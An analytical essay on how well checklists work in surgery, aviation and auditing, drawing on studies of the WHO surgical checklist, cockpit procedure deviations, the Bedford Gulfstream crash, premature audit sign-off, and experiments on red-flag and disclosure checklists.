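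The two rates imply that the 820 operations with incomplete or unused checklists had a complication rate of about 15%, also well below the original 19.9%. Either the checklist did some good even when teams skipped parts of it, or something else was improving as well. The share of orthopaedic operations, which had relatively few complications, also rose, from 33% before the checklist to 55% among operations with a completed one. Adjusting for specialty and for patients' health barely changed the estimated effect, but that analysis again left out the 820 operations.

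The randomisation was also weaker than the number of patients suggests. Only five specialties were randomly assigned a start date for the checklist. The dates were three to four weeks apart, so all five had switched within about four months. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing earlier operations with later ones. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate how similar outcomes were within each specialty, so the results are probably less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest.

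The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Nearly all of it came from the smaller hospital, where the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. At the large teaching hospital it fell from 1.4% to 1.3%.

In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) later analysed 3,702 operations at one of the hospitals to find which steps had made the difference. The share of patients given antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the share given a warming blanket from 35.3% to 42.4%. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. We would expect changes in these directions if reminders work, but the two steps changed too little to explain the whole fall in infections. Suppose the extra patients who got antibiotics in time had twice the average risk of infection, and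 the antibiotics removed it entirely. Infections would then have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points. The same generous assumptions for the blankets give another 1.1 points, which leaves more than a third of the 3.8-point fall unexplained.

Team communication might account for the rest, but the evidence is mixed. Operating room staff in a parallel survey said they could handle complex situations better with the checklist, but the hoped-for improvement in safety culture did not appear.

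### Completed checklists, careful teams and easier patients

If the checklist works, patients should do better when teams complete it. A study by van Klei and colleagues at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands seems to confirm this. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* (Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the study's odds ratios for death as 0.44 when teams completed the checklist, 1.09 when they completed part of it and 1.16 when they completed none of it. Only the first was a significant reduction.

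However, completed checklists may simply be more common in easier cases. According to a Reuters report on Fox News, *Surgery Checklist Works, but Benefits Vary* (2015), critically ill patients who needed emergency surgery in Utrecht were less likely to have a completed checklist. Similarly, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. A checklist can also be incomplete because the patient died during surgery, leaving the team with no recovery plan to discuss.

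Urbach and colleagues quote different odds ratios from the same Dutch study: 0.23 for completed checklists, 1.16 for partly completed ones and 1.57 for those not completed. This is probably because their figures adjust less for how ill the patients were. If so, adjusting more for illness raised the odds ratio for completed checklists from 0.23 to 0.44, and better adjustment might shrink the apparent benefit further. The death rate across all patients, which fell from 3.1% to 2.8%, is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on whose checklist the team completed.

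Another problem is that teams that always complete the checklist may also be quicker to notice a falling blood pressure or a wrong dose. Completion would then partly measure the team's conscientiousness, which procedure is supposed to replace. This may partly explain the result for a heart surgery checklist in Brazil. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* (2022) reports that deaths were 62% lower when the checklist was used, a larger effect than in any of the studies above that compared whole periods.

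*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017) used data from the International Surgical Outcomes Study on 44,814 patients who had planned surgery at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. Staff used the checklist for 90% of them. Of the patients for whom it was used, 0.4% died, compared with 1.0% of the others, and their odds of death were still about half as high after adjustment for age, illness and type of surgery. But the complication rates were almost identical, at 16.7% and 16.9%.

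This pattern is odd for a tool meant to prevent complications. It makes more sense if hospitals that use the checklist are also better at keeping patients alive after a complication, for example through closer monitoring or more intensive care beds. Abbott and colleagues say that the result may reflect better care in general.

They also combined the study with ten others in a meta-analysis, in which checklist use was associated with 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. But 87% of the variation in the results for deaths, and 89% for complications, came from differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Combining the studies also can't remove a bias that many of them share.

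### The dispute over Ontario

Supporters of the checklist mostly blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, who thought the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used". He also thought that three months was too soon to see an effect and that the mandate was premature. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, objected that the study was too small to detect a modest reduction in deaths. He argued that without a measure of actual use, the study was like a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

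Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that few critics had considered that the checklist might not work very well. The critics faulted methods that the celebrated earlier studies had also used. Urbach and colleagues also pointed out that halving deaths is implausible, since earlier estimates suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half.

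The short follow-up is the easiest of these explanations to test, and the evidence is mostly against it. The eight-hospital study started counting in the first week of use and still found a large effect. Urbach and colleagues got similar results over longer periods, and the study of children followed a full year of operations, starting after public reporting had begun. A small benefit could still take longer to appear. Gawande notes that in a US Veterans Administration programme, deaths began to fall after three months and kept falling for a year.

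Low risk only partly explains the small reduction in deaths among the Ontario patients. Three-fifths of them went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery, so few were likely to die with or without a checklist, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. But the death rate among emergency patients, who were at much higher risk, went from 4.51% to 4.12%, a reduction of about 9%, much the same as for all patients. If the checklist had halved deaths among high-risk patients, the reduction in this group would have been much larger.

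Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what the checklist requires. Urbach and colleagues argue that site marking, identity checks and oxygen monitoring had long been standard there. That would fit the reminder explanation, because reminders don't help teams that already remember the steps. But rich hospitals can neglect standard steps too. At one of the four rich hospitals in the 2009 study, teams had confirmed the patient and the surgical site aloud in under 10% of operations, and only 57% of patients had received antibiotics correctly. Nobody measured these steps in Ontario before the mandate, so the argument remains a guess.

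The eight-hospital and Ontario studies both compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so the lack of a control group can't by itself explain why their results disagree. It does make both less trustworthy, especially the eight-hospital study, whose hospitals had agreed to take part and had a local leader in charge. The Norwegian trial makes it harder to attribute every benefit to weak study design, but it included only five randomised specialties, too few to settle the question.

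That leaves commitment and actual use. Urbach and colleagues tested for commitment by comparing early and late adopters, assuming that more committed hospitals would start sooner, and found no substantial difference. This test is crude because the adoption date records when managers introduced the checklist, and surgeons may have felt differently about it. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special intervention or educational programme, but the province did not require team training.

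Better results elsewhere often came with more effort. According to Gawande, the Veterans Administration gave staff at 74 hospitals a day of team training along with the checklist, and deaths fell by 18% relative to comparison hospitals. Infection Control Today's *Post surgical hospital deaths decline* reports that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by about a third following the checklist's launch, with no such fall among patients treated without surgery. But hospitals there introduced the checklist alongside other surgical safety measures, according to a statement in Medical Xpress' *Hospital deaths after surgery fall* (2019). A checklist may help as part of a larger effort, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

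An 18% reduction is also barely within the range consistent with the Ontario result, so the two findings may not conflict. The checklist might prevent a modest share of deaths, and the much larger effects in some studies might come from additional training, unusually poor care beforehand, or comparisons that favoured the checklist. More recent work has not resolved this. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a narrative review from July 2026, still describes checklists as "associated with" fewer complications and deaths.

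We cannot tell from the Ontario data whether teams used the checklist to little effect or hardly used it. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but such figures often differ from what observers see. The distinction may not matter much to a government considering a similar mandate, since it would probably get the modest result either way. It matters a great deal for judging the steps themselves, because the result would count against them only if teams had carried them out.

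## How checks come to be recorded but not performed

Observers watching surgical teams have usually found that staff follow the safety checklist less faithfully than records show, and sometimes far less. One hospital in Adelaide, South Australia, recorded 100% compliance. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021) observed what staff did and put the figure at 3.5%.

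Scoring may explain part of the gap between recorded and performed checks. If an operation counts as compliant only when the team completes every item, a team that completes 18 of 19 items gets the same score as a team that completes none. Knowing which items teams skip is more informative than knowing whether they completed the whole list.

### What observers see in operating theatres

In Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, staff at ten hospitals watched 854 operations. The observers worked in the operating theatres but took no part in the operations they watched, and the teams did not know about the study. In an earlier survey, over 90% of responding hospitals in the state had said that they used the checklist. These are some of the rates for the pause before the first cut:

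| Item | Share of operations in which the team covered it |
|---|---|
| Correct patient and procedure | 95–99% |
| Surgical site | 91% |
| Everyone stops other activity | 77% |
| Prevention of blood clots | 65% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Essential scans on display | 36% |
| Team introductions | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 19% |
| Expected length of the operation | 16% |

Teams nearly always confirmed the patient's identity, which takes a few words and which everyone agrees is essential, but they mostly skipped the items that require someone to think ahead and tell the others. If the checklist works partly by making the team talk, many of these hospitals were leaving out part of what makes it work while reporting that they used it.

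Some of the omissions may have been sensible. Biffl and colleagues point out that people who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and that expected blood loss may not seem worth discussing before a routine hernia repair. They did not record how complex the operations were, so nobody can say how many of the skipped items mattered.

The observers also judged how engaged the teams were, and reported active participation by physicians in 71% of cases. In 9% they wrote that most of the team did not pay attention, and in 4% that the team was "just going through the motions". Each judgment is one colleague's impression, but the judgments don't simply duplicate the item counts. General surgeons covered fewer items than orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons did, yet observers rated their participation higher. Teams can apparently complete the list without paying much attention,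 or the reverse.

Studies outside Colorado found similar gaps between records and practice. Biffl and colleagues cite a study by Pickering and colleagues of 294 operations at five British hospitals. Administrative audits showed checklist use in 95% of cases, but observers saw active participation in 73% and heard the team communicate all of the information in 55%. At the hospital that Levy and colleagues studied, staff documented the pre-incision phase as complete in every case, but observers found that teams skipped most of the items or did not address them as intended. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams started the checklist in over 90% of cases but carried out the final phase, before the patient leaves the room, in less than half. A record that a team "used the checklist" therefore doesn't show whether the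 team finished it.

### Looking without seeing

Aviation has better evidence of how checks deteriorate, because researchers have observed pilots in the cockpit and aircraft record the pilots' voices and the movements of the controls.

Airline pilots usually prepare the aircraft in two passes. In the first, called a flow, a pilot sets the switches and checks the instruments in a fixed order. The crew then runs a checklist covering the most critical of those items. One pilot reads out an item (the challenge), the other looks at it and states its condition (the response), and the first pilot cross-checks. For example, the response to "landing gear" is "down, three green", which refers to the three green lights that show the wheels have locked into place.

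Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, found that crews often departed from this routine. Some read out several items at once, some left a checklist unfinished after an interruption, and some saw a wrongly set item as correct. Two decades later, Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, counted such departures on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit's spare seat and noted every deviation from the airline's procedures, however small. The total came to 899: 194 in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot, and 314 in flying and operating the aircraft. The checklist deviations were of six kinds:

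| What the crew did | Times |
|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and used the checklist to set the items | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or gave an incomplete or wrongly worded response | 42 |
| Ran the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the checklist from memory instead of reading it | 17 |
| Failed to call for the checklist | 13 |

Crews made fifteen deviations per flight, which Dismukes and Berman estimate was well under 1% of their opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists alone had 197 items, and a pilot can get each item wrong in several ways.

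Several of these deviations remove a safeguard without leaving any sign that it is gone. A pilot who skips the flow makes one pass instead of two. With one airline's descent checklist, this meant that nobody scanned the flight instruments for failures, because that step was in the flow but not on the list. A pilot who answers from memory may sincerely recall setting the switch a minute ago, but Dismukes and Berman warn that the memory may come from an earlier flight, perhaps the same morning. A pilot who recites the list without the card has nothing to check it against if an item is missing.

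Pilots can also look at a switch and not see how it is set. They have seen it in the right position on hundreds of flights and have just set it, or think they have, so they glance at it and see what they expect. Eye-tracking studies at NASA found the same thing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. With enough repetition, pilots may respond before they have looked, and may not notice.

The worst case that Dismukes and Berman describe is a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005. Somebody, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure system on manual. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedure, in the checklist before starting the engines, and in the checklist after take-off. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Investigators could not ask the pilots whether they had skipped the item or had looked at the setting without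 noticing that it was wrong.

Even careful pilots can have such lapses. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) examined a random sample of 1,299 safety reports, 75 of which described memory failures. They attribute these failures to how normal memory handles well-practised routines, not to a lack of expertise. Practice may even increase the risk, because it makes the routine automatic. Telling people to be more careful probably does little if they already believe they did the check.

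Crews in the NASA study caught only 18% of the deviations. They caught 35% of the mistakes in operating the aircraft, 14% of the checklist deviations and 6% of the monitoring deviations. Even the 14% overstates how well crews caught checklist deviations, because in 10 of the 28 they caught, one pilot forgot to call for a checklist and the other suggested it. They caught 18 of the 181 checklist deviations of other kinds, or about 10%. They caught only one of 113 omissions of a required verification.

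If a pilot sets a control wrongly, the aircraft eventually does something unexpected, but skipping a check changes nothing if the item was already right. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no effect other than weakening the safeguard. Pilots who deviate from procedure therefore learn, almost every time, that doing so was harmless.

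### From skipping a check to forgetting it exists

Dismukes and Berman did not try to separate deliberate shortcuts from slips, because an observer can rarely tell which is which. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because the threat of being caught may change the behaviour of a pilot who has decided that a check is pointless, but it can't help one who thinks the check is done.

Crews that deviated more from procedure before take-off also deviated more afterwards (r = 0.54), which does suggest that crews differ in how strictly they follow it. If the pilots themselves explain this correlation, they differ in care even in the highly regulated setting of an airline cockpit. But weather, workload and aircraft type could also affect a whole flight, and Berman recorded more checklist deviations on the aircraft and procedures that were most familiar.

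The clearest case of deliberate skipping is the crash of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet at Bedford, Massachusetts, in May 2014. The G-IV has a gust lock, which holds the movable surfaces on the wings and tail still so that wind cannot damage them while the jet is parked. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots forgot to release the lock when they started the engines, then skipped the flight-control check, in which a pilot moves the controls to make sure they are free. The jet could not lift off and ran into a ravine, killing all seven people on board.

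The flight data showed that the pilots had not performed a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The NTSB concluded that the noncompliance was intentional and habitual. It thinks the pilots decided at some point to skip the check, and that skipping it then became normal. By the night of the crash they may no longer have been deciding at all. The report calls this growing gap between written procedure and practice "procedural drift". Its explanation, which is consistent with the NASA figures, is that a crew that never finds anything wrong comes to see the check as unimportant.

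Recorder data published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) show the pilots drifting away from the checks. They made two complete and 16 partial checks in 176 take-offs, counting the last. Twelve of these 18 checks were in the first 47 take-offs, or about one in four, and only six were in the remaining 129, or about one in 21. Both complete checks were in the first 14 take-offs.

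The operator looked well run on paper. Its manual required pilots to complete all checklists, and a letter from the owners threatened dismissal for wilful disregard of procedures. It had passed two independent safety audits. The second, in 2012, verified that the company had proper checklists, but the auditor did not observe a flight because none was scheduled then. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these procedures, was one of the two pilots who ignored them. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of any of the five checklists due before take-off. A pilot who had flown with the pilot in command told investigators that this colleague had memorised the checklists and did not normally ask for them.

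The NTSB asked the industry to find out how common the omission was. In response, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) published *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non-Compliance* says that crews made an incomplete check or none before nearly 18% of 144,000 flights. The Bedford pilots were therefore extreme, but many other crews skipped at least part of the check. Airline crews take deliberate shortcuts too. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49% of which included at least one instance of intentional noncompliance.

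The NTSB suspects that the Bedford pilots drifted from procedure together because they flew almost exclusively with each other, whereas airline pilots often work with new colleagues and have to do things the standard way. The NASA study seems to contradict this, since crews on their first day together made more deviations than other crews (18.6 per flight against 13.9). Both could be true, because pilots who have just met may coordinate badly for a day or so, while pilots who have flown together for years may have agreed, perhaps without discussing it, on which steps to ignore.

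### Signing for audit work that nobody did

In auditing, supervisors see little more than the record. Junior staff work through a programme of steps, such as tracing a sample of invoices to delivery notes, and sign for each one. Researchers call it premature sign-off when an auditor signs for a step before completing it.

Surveys give very different rates of premature sign-off. In Raghunathan's *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (1991), 85% of 409 respondents employed by the eight largest accounting firms said they did it rarely, very rarely or never. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) reports that about 58% of the same respondents had done it at some point in their careers. Together these figures imply that roughly 42% had never done it, 43% had done it rarely or very rarely, and 15% more often. Arnold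 and colleagues also cite a 1997 survey by Reckers and colleagues, in which 78% admitted to it within the past year, and a 1991 survey by McNair, in which only 21% of 150 staff accountants admitted to it at all.

The comparison between 78% in one year and 58% in a career is weak evidence that the problem was getting worse, though Arnold and colleagues suggest it may have been. The 1997 survey covered only 119 auditors, all "seniors" (the rank that typically runs the work on site), and Raghunathan had found that senior staff were the most likely to sign off prematurely. All of these figures also depend on auditors admitting to something that can get them fired.

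The two main reasons auditors give are lack of time and a belief that the step doesn't matter, much as the Bedford pilots seem to have thought about the control check. Willett and Page's British study, *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996), asked newly qualified accountants about similar shortcuts. According to Arnold and colleagues, the accountants' reasons were budget pressure (60.5%), unimportant work (41.1%) and boring work (30.3%). Shortcuts were more common where people thought their firm accepted them.

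When auditors lie about how long their work took, later time budgets can get tighter. In McNair's survey, 63% of the accountants admitted to underreporting their time. Suppose a firm allows 10 hours for a task that takes 14. A diligent auditor who wants to look efficient may finish the work and report 10 hours. The audit is sound, but whoever plans next year's audit sees only the reported 10 hours and may allow nine. Eventually somebody who inherits the tighter budget can't or won't work the unpaid hours, and signs for a step they haven't done.

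But tighter budgets don't always lead to more false signatures. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) cites research by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan in which premature sign-off rose with the tightness of the budget up to a point and then fell. Perhaps staff stop pretending once everyone can see that a budget is impossible. When Arnold and colleagues gave a hypothetical case to 200 partners and managers in Western Europe, a history of missing time budgets made an auditor more likely to underreport hours, but not to sign off prematurely.

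McNair's survey also shows that auditors are often negligent even in steps they complete. While 21% admitted to premature sign-off, 60% admitted to accepting a weak explanation from a client and 43% to not pursuing a questionable item. Those auditors may have followed the procedure as written, for example by asking the client about an odd payment, recording the answer, and truthfully signing off.

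The records can also be entirely fake. In 2024 the US securities regulator, the SEC, found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and documented planning meetings that never took place. The law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud*, adds that one employee used several people's usernames to sign off all the papers for an audit within seconds. This batch ticking was visible in the timestamps, but only to someone who checked them.

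### Which designs narrow the gap

Reading items aloud is the easiest remedy. A silent tick doesn't show what the person did, but colleagues can hear that nobody has mentioned the gust lock, and a voice recorder captures the omission. After the Bedford crash, the NTSB recommended that safety auditors check whether crews use a "challenge-verification-response" format, in which someone must look at the item before answering.

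But the airline crews in the NASA study already used challenge and response, and they still answered without looking. A spoken answer doesn't show that the pilot checked, so much of the need for care moves to the second pilot, who has to notice that the first didn't look and be willing to object. Monitoring captains caught 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught only 12% of the flying captain's. The study could not establish whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often.

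A checklist can make a careless answer harder to give. A pilot can say "set" without looking, but has to read or remember the number on a dial to report it. One first officer whom Berman observed pointed at each switch while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the panel. Dismukes and Berman recommend a separate response for each component of an item, although they did not test whether this reduces errors.

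Shorter lists may help too, since long ones can teach people to skim. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described a dispute between engineers' logic, which favours listing every item that could be wrong, and a psychological approach, which allows for the limits of the people using the list. Dismukes and Berman's findings support the psychological approach. They found that one airline's checklist repeated almost everything in the preceding flow, and they suspect pilots merged the two because doing both seemed redundant.

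Assigning responsibility for each checklist item seems to help in surgery. Jain and colleagues made members of the operating team responsible for particular items and gave them a memory aid and some training, and completion rose from 27% of items to 77%. The study compared 45 operations before the change with 59 afterwards, so other things may also have changed, and the improvement can't be credited to the division of responsibility alone because the team was also trained.

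Direct observation can both expose the gap and narrow it. The Adelaide hospital raised use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of changing the process, measuring the result and adjusting, though this still left more than a third of operations without it. Fridrich, Imhof and Staender (2022), in *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, also found that compliance improved when colleagues watched each other and gave immediate feedback.

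Observation still depends on care, because the observer has to pay attention, recognise a perfunctory check, and say so to a colleague. An observer can go through the motions as easily as a surgeon can. People may also behave better only while somebody is watching, which is why the Colorado observers worked in secret. The NTSB doubted that an auditor on board the Bedford jet would have discovered how much the pilots usually skipped.

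A recorder avoids some of these problems. It runs on every flight, and a simple query of its data can show whether the pilots moved the controls through their full range before take-off. The Bedford aircraft's recorder had held this evidence all along, but the operator had no programme for analysing it, so nobody looked until investigators did after the crash. This method also works only for steps that leave a physical trace, such as moving the controls, and can't show whether a pilot glanced at a gauge.

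Only a physical interlock can make the pilot's diligence nearly irrelevant. The Gulfstream had a gust lock that was supposed to stop the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to gather significant speed, and the NTSB thinks that limit would most likely have prevented the accident. But on nine other aircraft of the same type, the levers moved between 18 and 24 degrees with the lock on. At Bedford, the pilot in command felt the restriction, engaged the automatic throttle and carried on. An interlock that stops the levers halfway serves only as a warning, so it still depends on the crew to heed it.

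The defect in the interlock also came from a skipped check, because nobody had tested whether the mechanism worked. Gulfstream had used a review of engineering drawings to show that it met the regulations, and the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft on that basis. An interlock therefore moves the need for care from the pilots to the people who design, test and maintain it. This is usually a good trade, because a designer has time to think and has to get it right only once, while a pilot has to get it right before every take-off. But one lapse by the designer ends up in every aircraft.

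Automatic warnings and electronic checklists are weaker versions of the same idea. Boeing's electronic checklist for the 777, which Boorman (2001) describes, was designed to prevent the errors that crews make with paper ones. Some electronic checklists can also sense whether an item is set correctly, so a pilot's false answer about that item no longer matters. But people come to rely on such aids. Pilots in the NASA study often left out the required call at 1,000 feet before levelling off, or waited for an automatic chime to prompt it, although the call was meant to be independent of the chime. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, list three airliners that tried to take off without their flaps set, in 1987, 1988 and 2008. In all three cases, the crew forgot to set the flaps and the warning system failed.

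Auditors and other reviewers can borrow only part of this. An audit firm's software could block a signature until somebody attaches a document, or prevent one person from signing as five. It could detect that the document was last year's with a new date only if somebody had programmed it to compare the two, and it could not detect whether the auditor had thought about what the document said.

PwC's audits of the Chinese property developer Evergrande failed in two ways. China's securities regulator found that 88% of PwC's records on the developer's projects did not match the work done, according to ABC News' *China hands PwC a 6-month ban and fine*. Some projects that the auditors had accepted as ready for delivery were still vacant land. Stricter control of the records might have prevented some of this. Hong Kong's regulator found a different failure, according to The Accountant's *AFRC hits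 PwC with 38.3m fine and curbs over Evergrande audits*. Auditors had inspected some of the sites and had evidence that the buildings were unfinished, but the team accepted company records showing them as complete. Compulsory site visits would not have helped there, because the auditors had already visited.

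## How fixed lists fare against hidden fraud

An auditor who honestly performs every step can still miss a fraud, because the people committing it often know the steps. A surgical team that forgets an antibiotic doesn't forge a record to hide the omission, but a finance director who invents sales can forge the contracts and delivery notes to support them, and may have watched the same audit firm work for years.

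### Evidence arranged for the auditor

Suppose an audit firm tests every sale above €50,000 and none below. Honest mistakes happen on both sides of the threshold, so the rule catches a good share of them. But a sales director who remembers which invoices the auditors asked for last year can invent €1 million of revenue with 25 fake invoices of €40,000 each, and the auditors will test none of them.

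If the auditors instead tested a random tenth of the small invoices, they would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of picking at least one of the fakes. Knowing the rule would no longer help the director much. But random selection doesn't help auditors recognise a fake once they have picked it, and they might still accept one that came with a convincing delivery note.

The same problem affects how auditors divide their time. They normally concentrate on the accounts most likely to contain errors, which gives managers a reason to put false figures in the accounts that look safe. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* tested this with an experimental audit game and found that auditors did not naturally allow for managers responding this way.

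Auditors don't learn much from experience either, because most of them rarely encounter a major fraud, and an audit that missed one looks like an audit of an honest company.

Fraudsters have less control over what their colleagues say than over documents. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Brady Ware. These figures are weak evidence of how well audits work, because they include only discovered frauds and many kinds of workplace fraud are too small for an outside auditor to look for.

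### Red-flag checklists and standard programmes

A red-flag checklist lists circumstances that make fraud more likely. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood gave auditors a checklist of 19 yes-or-no items from a US auditing standard. The items include whether a single person or small group controls management, whether pay depends on aggressive accounting, and whether the company is close to bankruptcy.

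A code review checklist directs the reviewer to a possible error, but a red flag in an audit is only a reason for suspicion, and many honest companies have a few. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud, and a particular warning sign appears in 8 of those 10 and in 300 of the 990 honest ones. Only 8 of the 308 companies with the warning sign, or under 3%, are then fraudulent. The auditor has to judge what the flags mean in combination, and a checklist doesn't help with that.

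A standard audit programme, used later in the process, sets out the tests for each account, such as writing to a sample of customers to confirm what they owe. Auditors can add tests if they suspect fraud, but the programme gives them a respectable plan even if they haven't thought about fraud.

In the classic experiment on red-flag lists, summarised by Wood, Pincus (1989) asked auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a company with or without a red-flag questionnaire. The questionnaire made no significant difference when the company was honest. When the company was fraudulent, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than auditors without it. Pincus suggested that unaided auditors may have concentrated on the bad signs, while the questionnaire led others to weigh a more balanced set of good, neutral and bad ones. A fraudulent company usually looks normal in most respects, so a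 balanced set of signs can make the risk seem lower than it is.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested a standard risk checklist and a standard audit programme on a real fraud from a case brought by the US securities regulator. Sixty-nine auditors rated the fraud risk and planned an audit with the checklist, the programme, both or neither. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests than those who had to design their own, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. The programme may have anchored auditors to routine tests, which the perpetrators had presumably prepared for.

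A low rating can do further damage by making auditors more willing to believe what they hear later. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were more inclined to believe the client than a control group was when given no information about the risk.

Asare and Wright found no link between how risky auditors thought a company was and how effective their planned tests were. An auditor can suspect that managers are dishonest without knowing how they are cheating. So even a checklist that raised suspicion wherever it was deserved might leave auditors doing the wrong tests.

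### Why a list might lower suspicion

Wood proposed that red-flag lists make auditors more vulnerable to the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. An auditor may treat the list as a description of a typical fraudulent company and compare the client with it. Details about the client that don't match the description then seem reassuring, even if they have nothing to do with fraud.

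To test this, Wood gave 140 senior auditors from four large firms a description of an invented textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on fairly aggressive sales goals, and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers received fixed salaries and six of the seven directors were outsiders. Half of the auditors also read irrelevant facts, for example that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays. Auditors then rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9:

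| Company | Auditors had | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Red-flag list | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Low risk | No list | 5.61 | 5.37 |
| High risk | Red-flag list | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| High risk | No list | 6.07 | 6.60 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the average rating by 0.63 points among auditors with the list and raised it by 0.15 among those without it. Wood concludes that the list impaired judgment, but the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test, or 0.08 on the usual two-tailed one). Another result in the table favors the list. When auditors saw only relevant facts, those with the list rated the high-risk company almost a point higher than those without it.

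Auditors with the list also seem to have distinguished the two companies better. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, they rated the high-risk company 1.55 points above the low-risk one, compared with 0.85 points for auditors without the list. The difference between these gaps could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if lists simply made auditors worse at judging fraud. Wood also did not reproduce the harm that Pincus found. When the evidence included irrelevant facts, as it would in a real audit, auditors rated the high-risk company nearly the same with the list (6.50) as without it (6.60).

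### Ticking every box and accepting the accounts

Some checklists don't concern fraud but may still affect how critical an auditor is. Auditors use a disclosure checklist to check whether a company's accounts contain all the information that accounting standards require, not whether the company chose its accounting methods fairly. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) describes an experiment with 55 auditors at a large firm in the Netherlands. It tested whether completing such a checklist would make auditors more willing to accept aggressive accounting, meaning methods that stretch the rules without clearly breaking them.

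One of the two cases concerned a patent that stood in the company's books at €12 million before a write-down. The company could have sold the patent for €11 million after costs, or kept using it and expected to earn €9 million. Management had used the sale value two years earlier but now used the lower figure, which raised the year's loss on the patent from €1 million to €3 million. Managers had already missed their bonuses for the year, and taking a large loss at once would make later profits look better.

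One of the 14 checklist items for this case was whether the company had disclosed which of the two values it used. It had, so the correct answer was yes, but an auditor could give that answer without learning whether the switch was justified.

In the other case, a company struggling to meet the conditions of a bank loan started counting profit on a six-year building project. Costs had exceeded earlier estimates, and a court had provisionally awarded €5 million to neighbours who objected to the project. Again, the company disclosed everything relevant on the list.

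Auditors rated the acceptability of each method on an eleven-point scale. With the checklist, ratings averaged 6.22 for the patent and 5.78 for the building project. Without it, both averaged 4.21. These differences, about 0.97 and 0.85 standard deviations, are very large for a list that contained no information about what the auditors were judging.

Van Rinsum and colleagues think two biases affected the auditors. The first is automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a decision aid. Auditors who rely on the list may look only at what it mentions, and take the complete set of disclosures as a sign that the accounting is sound. The second is acceptability bias, a tendency to favour conclusions that will please the person the auditor answers to. A completed list gives auditors a respectable reason to agree with the client.

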